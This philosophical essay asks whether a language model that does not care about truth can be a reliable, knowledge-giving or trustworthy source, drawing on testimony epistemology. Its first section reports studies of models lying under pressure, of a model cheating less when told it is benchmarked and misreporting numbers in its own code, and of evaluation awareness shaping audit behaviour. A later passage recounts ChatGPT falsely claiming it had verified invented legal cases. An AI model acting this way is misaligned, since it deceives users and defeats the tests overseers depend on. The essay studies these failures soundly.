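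### Do a model's traits hold?

Language models are convenient subjects for this kind of research because an experimenter can change one line of a prompt and leave everything else the same. An experimenter can also put the same model in exactly the same situation repeatedly, which is impossible with people, and the MASK results include tests repeated ten times. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent of cases on a single try. If it had had that chance of lying on every try in every situation, it would have lied at least once in ten tries in more than 99 percent of the situations, but it did so in only 63 percent. So whether GPT-4o lied depended much more on the situation than on chance. It seems to have had many narrow dispositions to lie or tell the truth in particular situations, rather than one general level of honesty.

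Some newer models respond to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a small experiment on tasks that gave models an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of its attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measured agent behavior. The same sentence made almost no difference for Claude Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. In other tests, Fable 5.2 sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code in a way that concealed what its solution was doing. The post calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

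The added sentence is more like the manager walking into the pharmacy than like a trivial influence such as a funny film. A pharmacist who checks her answers only when the manager is there does not care much about accuracy, and the same may be true of a model that cheats less when it learns of a test. But the model might instead be responding to information about the task's purpose. It could reasonably infer that people testing its behavior don't want shortcuts, whereas an ordinary user might only want the program to run faster. That inference would not explain why the model misreported its own numbers.

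Anthropic's examination of its models suggests that awareness of being tested often influences what they do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal workings review transcripts from an audit. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, the investigator linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. However, cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it made the model behave better, the audit would overstate how well the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

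### Building robustness into the competence

A reliabilist can accept most of this and still deny that a speaker needs a truth motive. Sosa defines a competence relative to conditions, so we can ask for one that covers more conditions. The store's assistant has a competence for telling the truth about drugs in ordinary conditions, but not in conditions that include a sale. If we need the wider competence, we should require a high rate of true answers in each condition, not just on average. By that standard the assistant scores 60 percent rather than 97, and a customer can see that it isn't good enough without asking about its motives.

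A competence this wide need not come from a truth motive. Nora has such a competence wherever inspectors can catch her. A store could give its assistant one by having a second program check every answer about a product against an independent database.

Developers can also train for robustness directly, as xAI did with Grok 4.1. In the MASK study, just adding a line that asked the model to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two small Llama models by about 12 and 9 percentage points. A method that adjusted the models' internal representations raised them by about 7 and 13. Neither method came close to eliminating lies, but both made truth-telling more robust without anyone having to establish that the models cared about truth.

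It is hard to know how far such a competence extends. We can easily define one that covers every condition in which a speaker would gain by saying something false, but nobody can test a speaker in all of them. According to Scale Labs, MASK's pressure prompts were tried out on models from 2024, and two-thirds of the examples are public. A developer could train a model to handle pressure of that kind perfectly and still not know how it would respond to a new kind. So the premise about track records is also an objection to the reliabilist, who can say what kind of competence we need but not how we could tell that a speaker has it.

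### A cause of robustness, or evidence of it?

If a truth motive is only one possible cause of robust truth-telling, a reliabilist has no reason to treat it as special. On Sosa's account, it would just be part of the inner nature that produces the competence. A responsibilist can say more for the motive if it is also evidence of how a person will behave. We can't observe Ellen in every situation where lying would benefit her, but if we know she cares about the truth, we can reasonably predict what she will do in situations we haven't seen.

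Suppose a customer thinks it equally likely that a new pharmacist is like Ellen or like Nora. Both kinds of pharmacist are truthful 99 percent of the time in ordinary conditions. When falsehood pays, pharmacists like Ellen are truthful 95 percent of the time and those like Nora 60 percent. A thousand true answers in ordinary conditions would not help the customer decide between them. But after one true answer under temptation, the probability that the pharmacist is like Ellen rises to

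0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61,

and after five it is about 0.91. The customer's estimate that the pharmacist will tell the truth the next time falsehood pays rises from 77.5 percent to about 92 percent, even if the next temptation is of a new kind.

The calculation shows how a motive could connect conditions we have tested with conditions we haven't. It works only if pharmacists like Ellen are truthful in nearly all tempting conditions, which the situationist challenge calls into question. It also assumes that the pharmacist doesn't know which temptations are tests. If pharmacists like Nora could recognize the tests and were as truthful in them as Ellen, five true answers wouldn't help the customer tell which kind of pharmacist she had. This is why the experiment with Fable 5.2 is worrying.

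The customer also relied on the pharmacist's record as evidence of her motive. A reliabilist might say that if we can learn about a speaker's motive only from her behavior, we could leave the motive out and predict directly from the behavior. But the same record can support different predictions, depending on what explains it. A pharmacist who has refused five times to lie for money might care about the truth, or she might be too rich to need the money. If her wealth explains the refusals, they are weak evidence of whether she would lie to please a friend.

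It would help to have evidence of the motive besides how the speaker behaves under pressure, and the MASK researchers found a little. They asked models to choose between many outcomes, including ten honest acts, such as admitting a costly mistake to a manager, and ten dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. From these choices they calculated how much more each model valued honesty than dishonesty. Models that valued honesty more tended to lie less often under pressure, with a correlation of about −0.52 when all cases were included. We would expect this if something like a motive were at work, but the same training might have produced both the stated preferences and the honest behavior without either causing the other.

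Understanding how a system works could also support predictions about new conditions, as knowing its motive could. Because engineers understand how a thermometer works, they are confident that it will be accurate at temperatures they have never tried. If researchers understood just as well how a language model arrives at its answers, they might be able to show that a sale could not affect what it says about drugs, without needing to ask what it cares about. At present they do not understand models that well. They also know less about how a model's apparent motives carry over to new situations than most people know about how their friends' motives do.

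So robustness does not establish that a speaker must have a truth motive, and reliabilists can account for what the patient needs. But they can't dismiss the question of motive as long as a concern for truth is one of the few things that might explain why a speaker would resist temptations nobody has thought of yet. If the store published its assistant's success rate on questions about its own products, the patient could do without such an explanation. She might need one again if the store found a new way to make money from her.

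## Can we gain knowledge from a speaker that does not care about the truth?

Suppose the store published good results for its assistant, and when the patient then asked about her two drugs, the assistant correctly told her they were dangerous together. She would be sensible to act on the answer, but it is less obvious that she would know it was true. She has not studied the drugs, so she could know this only because the assistant told her, and many philosophers hold that speakers cannot give others knowledge they do not have themselves.

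### Two accounts of learning from others

On the knowledge-transmission account, people learn from testimony when a speaker who knows something passes that knowledge on. Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, calls the view so popular that it must be part of folk epistemology. The view is appealing because a customer seems unable to learn from Nora whether two drugs interact if Nora has no idea. Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, adds that the account seems to explain why a customer's true belief is not just lucky, since it goes back to someone who already knew.

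The reliable-statement account concerns what the speaker says. A customer can learn from Nora if she would not have said that the drugs interact unless they did. The two accounts usually agree, because people who know about a subject tend to speak reliably about it. They disagree when a speaker who knows the truth would have said the same thing even if it were false.

Graham adapts a case of this kind from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A man visits his mother in the hospital and tells her that her grandson is fine. The boy has serious health problems, but he is well at the moment, and his father knows it. If the boy were sick or even dead, his father would still say he was fine to avoid upsetting her. So she doesn't seem to learn from her son that the boy is well, because she would have heard the same words either way.

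The shopping assistant in Liang and colleagues' experiment was rather like this father. After its training, it often said that a product had a feature even when its information showed the opposite. Even if the assistant knew about the products, a customer could not learn much from being told that one had the feature.

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, makes the more general claim that we may credit chatbots with knowledge because they are often right, but that they do not base what they say on this knowledge. This seems too sweeping, since the models that Şenol and colleagues tested generally answered from a document when it contained the answer and withheld an answer when it did not. But if Broersen is right about a particular model, its knowledge does not help the hearer.

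### The creationist teacher and the consistent liar

The hospital case suggests that a speaker's knowledge is not enough. Jennifer Lackey argues that it isn't necessary either. In her best-known case, Stella is a devout creationist schoolteacher who thinks the theory of evolution is false. But she also thinks her duty as a teacher is to present the theory that the scientific evidence supports, so she consults good sources and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from an earlier species. They believe her. Stella doesn't know that humans evolved, because she doesn't believe it, but her pupils seem to learn as much as they would from a teacher who believed it.

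In Lackey's other case, a brain lesion compels Bertha to lie about the wild animals she sees. She lies consistently, calling deer horses and horses deer. A neurosurgeon finds that he cannot safely remove the lesion, so he secretly creates a second one that distorts her beliefs about what she sees. When Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse. She still lies, so she says it was a deer. Nearly everything she says about wild animals is now true. One day she sees a deer near a trail and, intending to deceive Henry, tells him it was a deer. Henry believes her, and Lackey holds that he comes to know from her statement that there is a deer nearby.

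| Speaker | Aim in speaking | Knows it? | Would say it only if true? | Does the hearer seem to learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father in the hospital | To comfort his mother | Yes | No | No |
| Stella | To do her duty as a teacher | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bertha | To deceive | No | Yes | Yes |

The two cases support different conclusions about motive. Stella is dishonest in the sense that AI researchers use, since she asserts what she thinks is false. But she does seem to care whether her pupils get a well-supported answer, because she chooses her sources carefully and thinks she owes her pupils such an answer. A responsibilist could say that her conscientiousness makes her reliable, and that her case therefore shows only that a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing what she says.

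Bertha has no such concern, and wants Henry to believe something false. If he learns from her, a speaker can give knowledge without caring about the truth, and even while trying to deceive. Dr. Jones did want her statements to be accurate and operated for that reason, much as developers may train a model to be accurate. But his motive helps Henry only by making Bertha reliable, and she would be just as reliable if she had acquired the second lesion by falling off a ladder. We might call it lucky that she became reliable, but Henry would no more be right by luck than a customer whose pharmacist was nearly too ill to come to work.

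### Objections to the cases

A defender of the transmission account could reply that Stella may not know that humans evolved, but the biologists she read do, and perhaps she only relays their knowledge. Graham answers with a variant in which a creationist teacher becomes an expert on fossils through deep reading. On a field trip she finds a fossil proving that ancient humans once lived in the area, which nobody had known before. She tells her pupils that ancient humans lived there, though she doesn't believe it. If they learn this from her, they cannot be receiving knowledge that someone else already had.

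Robert Audi and Elizabeth Fricker suggest another reply, that the hearers do gain knowledge but not from testimony. Graham illustrates the distinction with Susan, whose patient is in a good mood when and only when the weather is sunny. He arrives in a good mood and remarks that it is sunny. She believes him because she knows that his good mood means sunny weather, not because he said so. Perhaps Henry and the pupils also treat what they hear as a clue, and rely on their own knowledge of how it relates to the facts.

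But Henry has no such knowledge, because he has never heard of Bertha's lesions. He believes her as he would believe anyone who told him about a deer. The pupils also respond to their teacher as they would to one who accepted evolution. Graham's answer therefore seems right. Someone who still wants to protect the transmission account would do better to deny that Henry knows there is a deer. I suspect many people would hesitate to say he knows this after hearing about the surgery.

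Yu thinks a less dramatic case is more persuasive. Suppose a colleague has wrongly convinced Ellen that her memory for drug names is failing. She still believes, correctly, that two drugs interact, and tells a customer so. Ellen arguably no longer knows this, because she is ignoring a good reason to doubt it. The customer has no such reason and seems able to learn from her. This is a good objection to the transmission account, but Ellen believes what she says and wants to get it right. We still need a case like Bertha's to show that we can gain knowledge from a speaker who has no truth motive.

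### Knowers and merely reliable speakers

In 2015 Fricker and Lackey debated whether knowledge or reliability should be central to the theory of testimony. Fricker gave several reasons for thinking the speaker should be a knower and not merely a reliable source. In her reply, *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony*, Lackey raised problems for those reasons and concluded that philosophers should focus on the speaker's reliability.

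Fricker's position depends on the view that a speaker who testifies properly expresses her knowledge. A discriminating hearer should therefore try to pick out statements that express knowledge, not just statements that happen to be true. This plausibly describes what we expect from each other. If Nora tells a customer that two drugs are safe together, and then admits that she has no idea, the customer can reasonably complain even if the drugs are safe.

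But a rule about how people ought to speak does not settle what happens when they break it. Yu similarly distinguishes the claim that speakers should know what they say from the claim that nobody can learn from a speaker who doesn't. Bertha thoroughly breaks the rule, yet her statements about deer remain a good guide to where the deer are. So Lackey seems to have the stronger argument about what is strictly necessary for learning from a speaker. Fricker can still say that knowledge normally makes speakers reliable, and that hearers are right to look for it in people.

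Sosa goes further by comparing testimony to reading an instrument. A driver can learn her speed from a speedometer, even though it has no knowledge and doesn't care about anything. She succeeds partly through her own competence in reading the dial and partly because other people designed and built the instrument well. Sosa thinks testimonial knowledge is similarly a success to which several people's competences contribute.

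Unlike speedometers, people can lie, so some philosophers conclude that we should demand more before we believe a person than before we believe our eyes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* reports two replies. People can also deceive our eyes, for example by putting out fake fruit, and a speaker could in principle be a reliable robot with no freedom to deceive. We would not need to ask about such a robot's motives. A language model is a less clear case, because a business's instructions can change what it says.

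### If the source has no knowledge

The transmission account has the awkward consequence that people who consult a language model might not gain knowledge from it. In *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, Baggio examines the principle that if someone knows something solely from a sender's testimony, the sender knows it too. Philosophers call this a counter-closure principle because it traces knowledge backward from the recipient to the source. We can use it to argue that the patient does not know what she thinks she has learned.

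1. If the patient knows solely from the model's testimony that her drugs are dangerous together, then the model knows it.
2. Nothing can know something without believing it.
3. The model has no beliefs.
4. So the patient doesn't know this solely from the model's testimony.

Someone with a functional account of belief could reject the third step, but Baggio accepts it and rejects the first. One reason to reject the first is the case of Stella. Another is that a similar principle about reasoning appears to be false, namely that if a person knows a conclusion she inferred from a single premise, she must also know the premise. Baggio discusses a man with a 7 p.m. meeting who looks at his watch, reads 2:58, and concludes that he isn't late. It is really 2:57, so he doesn't know that it is 2:58, but he surely knows that he isn't late.

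Some false premises do prevent knowledge. Suppose a student sees a classmate called Nogot driving a Ford, believes that Nogot owns it, and concludes that someone in the class owns a Ford. Nogot doesn't own one, but another classmate, Havit, does. The conclusion is true only by luck, so the student doesn't know it. Baggio explains the difference by asking what would happen if each person discovered the mistake. The man with the watch could still draw the same conclusion from a nearby truth, that it is about 2:58, whereas the student would have no reason left to believe that someone in the class owns a Ford.

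This may help address people's hesitation about Henry. He probably assumes, falsely, that Bertha believes what she says. But her reports about animals are nearly always correct, and this related truth supports the same conclusion. The patient may likewise assume that the model knows about drugs and wants to help her. If she is wrong, she can still base her belief on the model's reliability, provided that it is reliable and she has some evidence of this. The comparison is imperfect, because the man could work out the approximate time from what he had already seen, whereas Henry has no independent evidence about Bertha's lesions.

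Baggio's own example of learning from a machine is an imaginary medical system called HealthBot-X. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, and no doctor can explain them. The system suggests a rare disorder, stiff-person syndrome, and recommends an antibody test, which helps to confirm the diagnosis. Baggio argues that the doctors gain knowledge or understanding from a source that has none. The test weakens this example, because a careful doctor would have treated the suggestion as a hypothesis until the result came back, and the result gave the doctors evidence of their own. Baggio replies that the doctors gained a basic understanding from the system before the test added to it, but this is hard to accept if they did not yet know whether Tom had the disorder.

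AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better example because it predicted structures that biologists had been unable to work out, rather than just relaying what somebody already knew. Still, a biologist who believes one of its predictions presumably does so because earlier predictions matched experiments, which is more like using a well-tested instrument than taking someone's word.

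### Can a machine testify?

If a machine's answer isn't testimony, principles about testimony don't apply to it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three assumptions that lead philosophers to deny that machines can testify. They assume that a testifier must intend to testify, be assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and be something people can trust, not merely rely on. Even Lackey, whose account of knowledge seems favorable to machines, holds that we acquire testimonial beliefs from persons, who have intentions, goals and motives.

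The requirement of intention is the easiest to question, because people learn from diaries that the writers never meant anyone to read. The requirement of responsibility is harder to question. Sanford Goldberg observes that if a computer gives us false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, not the computer. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude that a machine's assertions can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. This would explain why a customer may prefer a pharmacist who has to answer for her advice. But Henry seems to learn about deer from Bertha, though she is hardly a responsible speaker on the subject.

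Baggio suggests a more modest way to assess a machine. We can say whether a heart pumps blood, and whether it does so reliably and in the normal way, without blaming it if it fails. We can similarly judge whether a medical system gives accurate information under normal conditions. This is a good way to assess instruments and organs, but it may not persuade people who think a testifier must be answerable to the person she addresses.

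Freiman accepts that the three requirements describe human qualities and proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if an AI system's output states or implies a claim, no other human is directly involved in generating or delivering the output, the person experiences it much like being told something by a human, and the claim is true. Recorded announcements and text messages read aloud by a phone do not qualify because a person composed them.

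This definition does not require the system to be reliable. Suppose a model guesses the birthday of someone it has hardly any information about and happens to be right. On this definition, the user knows the birthday because she has read a fluent, humanlike answer that is true. But she would have read an equally fluent answer if the guess had been wrong. Anyone who denies that the man with the faulty watch knows the time should also deny that she knows the birthday. Freiman's conditions distinguish AI-testimony from other ways of getting information, but we would have to add something like reliability to determine when it yields knowledge.

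In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new concepts help much and proposes that we reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. We could then ask what we would want to know about a human adviser with the same strengths and weaknesses. This method seems sensible as long as we notice where the comparison fails. For example, we might reasonably infer that a person who writes well about blood thinners has studied them, but the same inference is risky with a model.

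Fricker's discussion of automatic announcements suggests that the word "testimony" matters less than the dispute might imply. She calls a recorded message about train times "fake testimony" because nobody is telling the traveler anything. But she adds that a traveler who finds this out can still have a good basis for believing the message. So the traveler may know when her train leaves even if nobody told her. If the patient's model is only an instrument, the patient may know about her drugs in the same way. But people who learn from an instrument usually have some reason to think it works, so we have to ask what reason the patient has.

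### What the hearer has to go on

Philosophers disagree about how much reason a hearer needs to believe a speaker, even when the speaker is human. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, gives the example of a closed road. If a friend who is usually right and never lies tells you that the main road is closed, you have good reason to believe it. If a neighbor you have never met tells you the same thing, you have no evidence about whether he is reliable. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, say you need positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, so you should not yet take the neighbor's word. Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, say you may believe him unless you have a reason to doubt him.

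Fricker takes the more demanding view that a hearer should assess whether a speaker is sincere and competent, which means finding the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, confused or right. When Ellen warns a customer about two drugs, the best explanation is normally that she knows they interact and wants the customer to be safe.

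The patient cannot easily reason this way about a model. It may have warned her because the drugs interact, or because its training rewarded cautious answers regardless of the facts. If the model is indifferent to truth, she can't rule out the second explanation by appealing to its sincerity. She would need evidence about how often its warnings are correct, including how often it warns when there is no danger.

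A person can also lack good grounds for believing a reliable source because of how she came to consult it. In a case that Graham takes from Lackey, Pierre is in Chicago for the first time and asks Zoe how to get to the Sears Tower, only because she is the nearest passerby. Zoe knows the way and would not mislead him, but the people around her are liars or incompetents. According to Graham, Pierre does not learn the way, because asking a passerby in that part of the city is not a safe method.

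Suppose the patient finds ten apps that offer advice about drugs. One of them is right 99 percent of the time, and the others 70 percent. She picks one at random, happens to get the good one, and believes its answer. The app is very reliable, but her method would have given her a true answer only about

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.729,

or 73 percent of the time. If she had chosen the app because of published tests, the same answer from the same app would have left her much better placed.

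Fricker argues in *Unreliable Testimony* that if knowledge requires reliability, a listener who might easily encounter false testimony needs a filter that would detect and block it. The filter need not be conscious, but it has to work where she uses it. Fricker mentions a mechanic who is always right about cars and wildly wrong about driving directions. A customer who would believe him about anything lacks a good filter, although she may still get true answers as long as she only asks about her engine. Many people are in her position with a language model, whose competence can vary widely between subjects.

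### Why the usual checks work badly

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) examines five ways people filter what they read and argues that all of them work badly on chatbots.

The first is authority: we believe an established source and distrust a disreputable one. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be an authority, because it has no concern for truth and represents only what people say, not the world they describe. But an almanac has no concern for truth either, and people treat it as an authority because its contents have proved accurate. If a model proved just as accurate about common drugs, it would be odd to refuse it the same status on that subject.

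Magnus is more convincing about style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so an expert style is some evidence of expertise in a person. Models can write like experts whether or not they have the facts right. This problem has not shrunk as models have improved, because better prose makes the remaining errors harder to notice.

A reader can also ask whether a claim is plausible. In 2023 ChatGPT told Magnus that the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" took its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows nothing about the thesis can see that at least two of those names are wrong. But Magnus points out that plausibility is less help in deciding what to accept. A person will often tell us when she is guessing, while a chatbot may state a guess and a well-supported answer in the same way. Some models now abstain from most of the questions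 they cannot answer, so this complaint applies much less to them than to the ChatGPT of 2023.

Another method is to test a source on something we already know and trust it on other matters if it passes. Magnus calls this calibration, in a different sense from the match between confidence and accuracy. It works with people because it would be a coincidence if an expert's knowledge ended exactly where ours did. It can fail badly with a chatbot. ChatGPT gave good answers about inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and then poor ones about an obscure related thesis. A patient who tests a model on aspirin will learn little about how reliable it is on a rare cancer drug.

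Finally, we can consult several sources and believe what they agree on. This gives little protection if the sources are all chatbots, since they may make the same mistakes, or if we ask one chatbot repeatedly. Magnus recalls a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. It replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult. The cases did not exist, and a judge fined two lawyers for citing them. Magnus also wonders why anyone who will check a traditional source would bother with the chatbot. One reason is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A model that can search may lead the patient to the right leaflet in seconds, and she can then read the warning herself.

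Published success rates would help with most of these difficulties, but Magnus adds that they go out of date. A company may retrain or adjust a model between conversations, and a success rate for one company's model can't be used to judge another's. The patient therefore needs a recent success rate for the version she is using, measured on questions like hers.

DuVall concludes that language models can be credible experts in limited circumstances but not credible ordinary testifiers, which at first looks inconsistent. DuVall argues in the thesis that beliefs formed merely on a model's word are unjustified on reductionist, anti-reductionist and mixed accounts alike, but says more mildly in the introduction that such trust takes a lot of work on the hearer's part. One way to make sense of the contrast is that we usually know roughly what an expert's field is and have some evidence that she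 is good at it. A user could have the same sort of evidence about a model's record on drug interactions. But if he believes whatever it tells him about his neighbors, his taxes and the weather, he is trusting it as he would a friend he has long known to be honest and sensible.

Hila, who grants models only the kind of justification that comes from reliability, worries that the many people who depend on them for reliable answers will have less incentive to understand for themselves why those answers are true. This does not seem a serious loss for the patient, who was never going to study pharmacology and would otherwise have relied on Ellen. It would matter more if Ellen also stopped working out why answers are true, because the patient would then have no one to tell her when the model was wrong.

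We can therefore gain knowledge from a speaker that does not care about the truth, but one patient can have better reasons than another for believing the same true answer from the same reliable model. The first patient might choose the model because of recent tests on common drugs, and open the leaflet it cites. The second might choose it because it sounds like a doctor, and would probably have believed a less reliable model just as readily. Sosa might say that both have animal knowledge, but only the first has much of a perspective on why she is right.

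## Can such a speaker be trusted, or only relied on?

A patient who chose her model carefully may know from its answer that her two drugs are dangerous together, and she may count on it again next month. We might say she trusts it, as people say they trust a car that always starts. Many philosophers would reply that she only relies on it, because trust makes a person vulnerable to betrayal and a model cannot betray anyone. The distinction matters little while the answers are right, but if one is wrong, she will want to know whether somebody wronged her or a device failed.

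### Good will and betrayal

Baier points out in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that we can still rely on people after we have stopped trusting them. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go may still buy there, relying on new security guards to deter poisoners and on the shopkeeper's desire for profit to make him careful. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on his good will, which here means that he does not want his customers to come to harm.

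Her other example is Immanuel Kant's neighbors, who told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his habits had nothing to do with them. By contrast, a person who counts on someone's good will makes herself vulnerable to its limits. If it runs out, her prediction fails and she also learns how little the other person cared about her.

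On this account, trusting usually means entrusting. One person leaves something she values in another's care, and the other has some discretion about how to look after it. But that discretion has limits, and a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped, even if she meant well. A patient who asks a pharmacist about two drugs leaves it to the pharmacist to decide whether to mention a third risk or call the patient's doctor.

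Customers can rely on Nora but not trust her, since her fear of lawsuits is one of the motives that Baier sets apart from good will. Ellen's concern for the truth isn't enough to make her someone customers can trust, because she could care about the truth without caring about them. A botanist, for example, may love the truth and not mind if a stranger eats the wrong mushroom. Good will isn't enough either. The man who tells his mother in the hospital that her grandson is fine has plenty of it, and she still can't count on his word. To trust a speaker for an answer, we seem to need the speaker to have both concerns, and the truth motive that responsibilists describe supplies only one. So even a model that cared about the truth might not be something the patient could trust in this sense.

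Good will may be the wrong requirement for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports objections that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. We seem to trust strangers without supposing that they have any particular good will toward us, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. Zac Cogley addresses the trickster case by proposing that a person who trusts believes the other owes her good will. The trickster does not believe this about his victim.

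*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* adds that most of the literature misquotes Baier, who wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Later writers usually drop the second half, though it fits everyday cases better. If a passerby gives us careless directions, "betrayal" is a strong word, but he has let us down. The milder phrase does not obviously help the case for trusting the model, though, because Kant did not even let his neighbors down. The model could let the patient down only if the patient had more of a claim on it than the neighbors had on Kant.

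### Taking responsibility for what one says

A speaker might give the patient such a claim just by telling her something. Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend this idea, which philosophers call the assurance view of testimony. Suppose a customer sees Ellen's private notebook, in which she has crossed out a combination of two drugs. The crossing-out is evidence of what Ellen believes. When Ellen tells the customer not to combine the drugs, she also takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. On Moran's view, this gives the customer a reason to believe it that the notebook could not give. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker.

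An article in The Conversation applies the view to ChatGPT. If Roxy promises to water someone's tulips and carelessly lets them die, the owner can rightly feel betrayed, whereas he can only be disappointed if an automatic sprinkler fails to come on. Speakers who tell us that it is raining offer a kind of guarantee. If we learn that a speaker was only guessing, we feel let down even if the guess was right, because the guarantee was empty. A lie seems worse than an honest mistake because the liar uses our trust against us. The article concludes that ChatGPT offers no assurance because it cannot take responsibility for anything, and that it can say false things but cannot lie. This notion of lying is stricter than the one the MASK researchers use.

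The obvious objection is that an assurance is worth nothing if the speaker is unreliable. A pharmacist who knows nothing about drugs could accept full responsibility for what she tells a patient, and the patient would be no better informed. Now suppose the pharmacist is Ellen, and a man standing behind the patient overhears her. Ellen has given him no assurance, but he seems to learn about the drugs just as well as the patient does. Jennifer Lackey, who holds that learning from words depends on the reliability of the statement, has used an eavesdropper in this way. It seems that the patient and the eavesdropper both learn only because Ellen's statement is reliable, and that her assurance just adds a moral relationship with the patient.

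Defenders of the assurance view can reply that, on their view, an assurance gives a reason to believe only if the speaker is competent and sincere. The speaker must then be reliable for the assurance to count, but the assurance still matters, just as a check needs a signature as well as money in the account. The patient, unlike the eavesdropper, can also send a friend who challenges her belief to Ellen, who has undertaken to defend it.

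This shows that the assurance does something, but the comparison with a check is less helpful than it looks, because nobody gets the money without the signature, while the eavesdropper gets the knowledge without the assurance. So the assurance seems to affect who has to answer for the claim more than whether a listener can know it. It may still help indirectly, since people who must answer for what they say have a reason to be careful and to keep quiet when they are unsure.

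The practical danger for the patient is relying on an assurance that nobody has given. A model may write "I can confirm that these are safe together", which has the form of a guarantee, while the company warns on its website that the model's answers may be inaccurate, as OpenAI did when The Conversation published its article. Ellen could not give such a guarantee and also disclaim its accuracy without consequences.

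### Trusting others as one trusts oneself

The assurance view starts from what the speaker does, whereas Linda Zagzebski starts from the listener's self-trust. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), she argues that this self-trust commits the listener to trusting other people.

1. The patient wants the truth, but she can't show that her own faculties lead to it without using those same faculties.
2. So she has to trust them, and when she reflects, she trusts them most when she is conscientious, meaning that she is using them as well as she can to get the truth.
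3. Other people have much the same faculties, and some of them are just as conscientious.
4. Consistency requires her to treat like cases alike.
5. So she has a reason to trust other conscientious people too.

The patient's reason to trust Ellen is only provisional. If Ellen is conscientious but judges poorly which studies to believe, the patient loses that reason when she learns of Ellen's mistakes. But the patient does not need a list of Ellen's past successes before trusting her, just as she never needed a list of her own before trusting herself.

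A source that is more accurate but not conscientious gets no such head start, because it lacks the quality that the patient trusts in herself. A model's faculties are also very different from hers. A model with a truth motive in the strict functional sense might still count as conscientious, but suppose that the patient's model has no such motive.

Zagzebski's argument then gives the patient no reason to trust it, but another part of the book suggests why she should believe it anyway. Zagzebski holds that a person may take someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that believing what the authority believes is more likely to get her to the truth than working it out herself. She should then let the authority's view replace her own reasons rather than weigh it alongside them.

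Suppose that the patient gets 60 percent of yes-or-no questions about drugs right and the model gets 97 percent right, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

(0.97 × 0.40) / (0.97 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 0.60) ≈ 0.96.

She does best to follow the model whether or not its answer matches hers, unless she has information about her own case that it lacks. Zagzebski was writing about authorities who are people with beliefs, but the calculation doesn't depend on the authority being a person, having beliefs or being conscientious.

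It does depend on the 97 percent, a figure the patient read somewhere and did not measure herself. She is entitled to believe it only if she has reason to think whoever did the testing was competent and honest. So a conscientious person can defer to a source that isn't conscientious, but when she does, she will usually be trusting some conscientious people too.

### Obligations that come from a function

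So far, the model is only something to rely on. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think we can say more for it. They agree that trustworthiness is more than reliability, but they think the usual accounts of the difference are too centered on people. Whether a self-driving car is trustworthy seems a sensible question with a real answer, and we don't first have to find out whether the car has good will.

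They also consider Katherine Hawley's view that a person is trustworthy if she avoids unfulfilled commitments, whatever her motives. This requires less of a speaker's psychology, but it allows someone to be trustworthy by making no commitments at all. A self-driving car that refused to commit to taking anyone anywhere would be a poor example of a trustworthy machine, and so would a model that abstained on every question.

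On their own account, being trustworthy at a task means having a strong disposition to fulfill one's obligations to do it. The stronger the disposition, the more trustworthy the agent, and context determines how strong it must be for us to call the agent simply "trustworthy". Things without minds can meet this definition because functions create norms. For example, a heart that beats at the wrong rate is not working as it ought to.

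An artifact's design function is what its makers intended it to do. Its etiological function is what things of its type have done in the past that benefited people and that helps explain why such things still exist. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses. If the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detecting program whose designers have left it unable to recognize the most ordinary tumors. It works as designed, but it isn't trustworthy, because programs of that kind still exist because they have succeeded in finding tumors.

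The account can also explain the long lists of qualities, such as safety, fairness and transparency, that companies and governments say trustworthy AI should have. A quality belongs on the list for a given system if the system needs it to perform its function. A program that scores people's credit should be explainable, because applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A program that reads medical scans may not need to explain itself to patients, who could not follow the explanation.

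On this account, whether the patient's model violates an obligation when it misinforms her about drugs depends on what the model is for. People kept using chat assistants partly because the answers were true and partly because they were pleasant and easy to read. The model violates an obligation if truth is part of why people kept using it, but not if pleasantness is the whole explanation, as it might be for a shopping assistant that gets higher ratings by giving customers good news.

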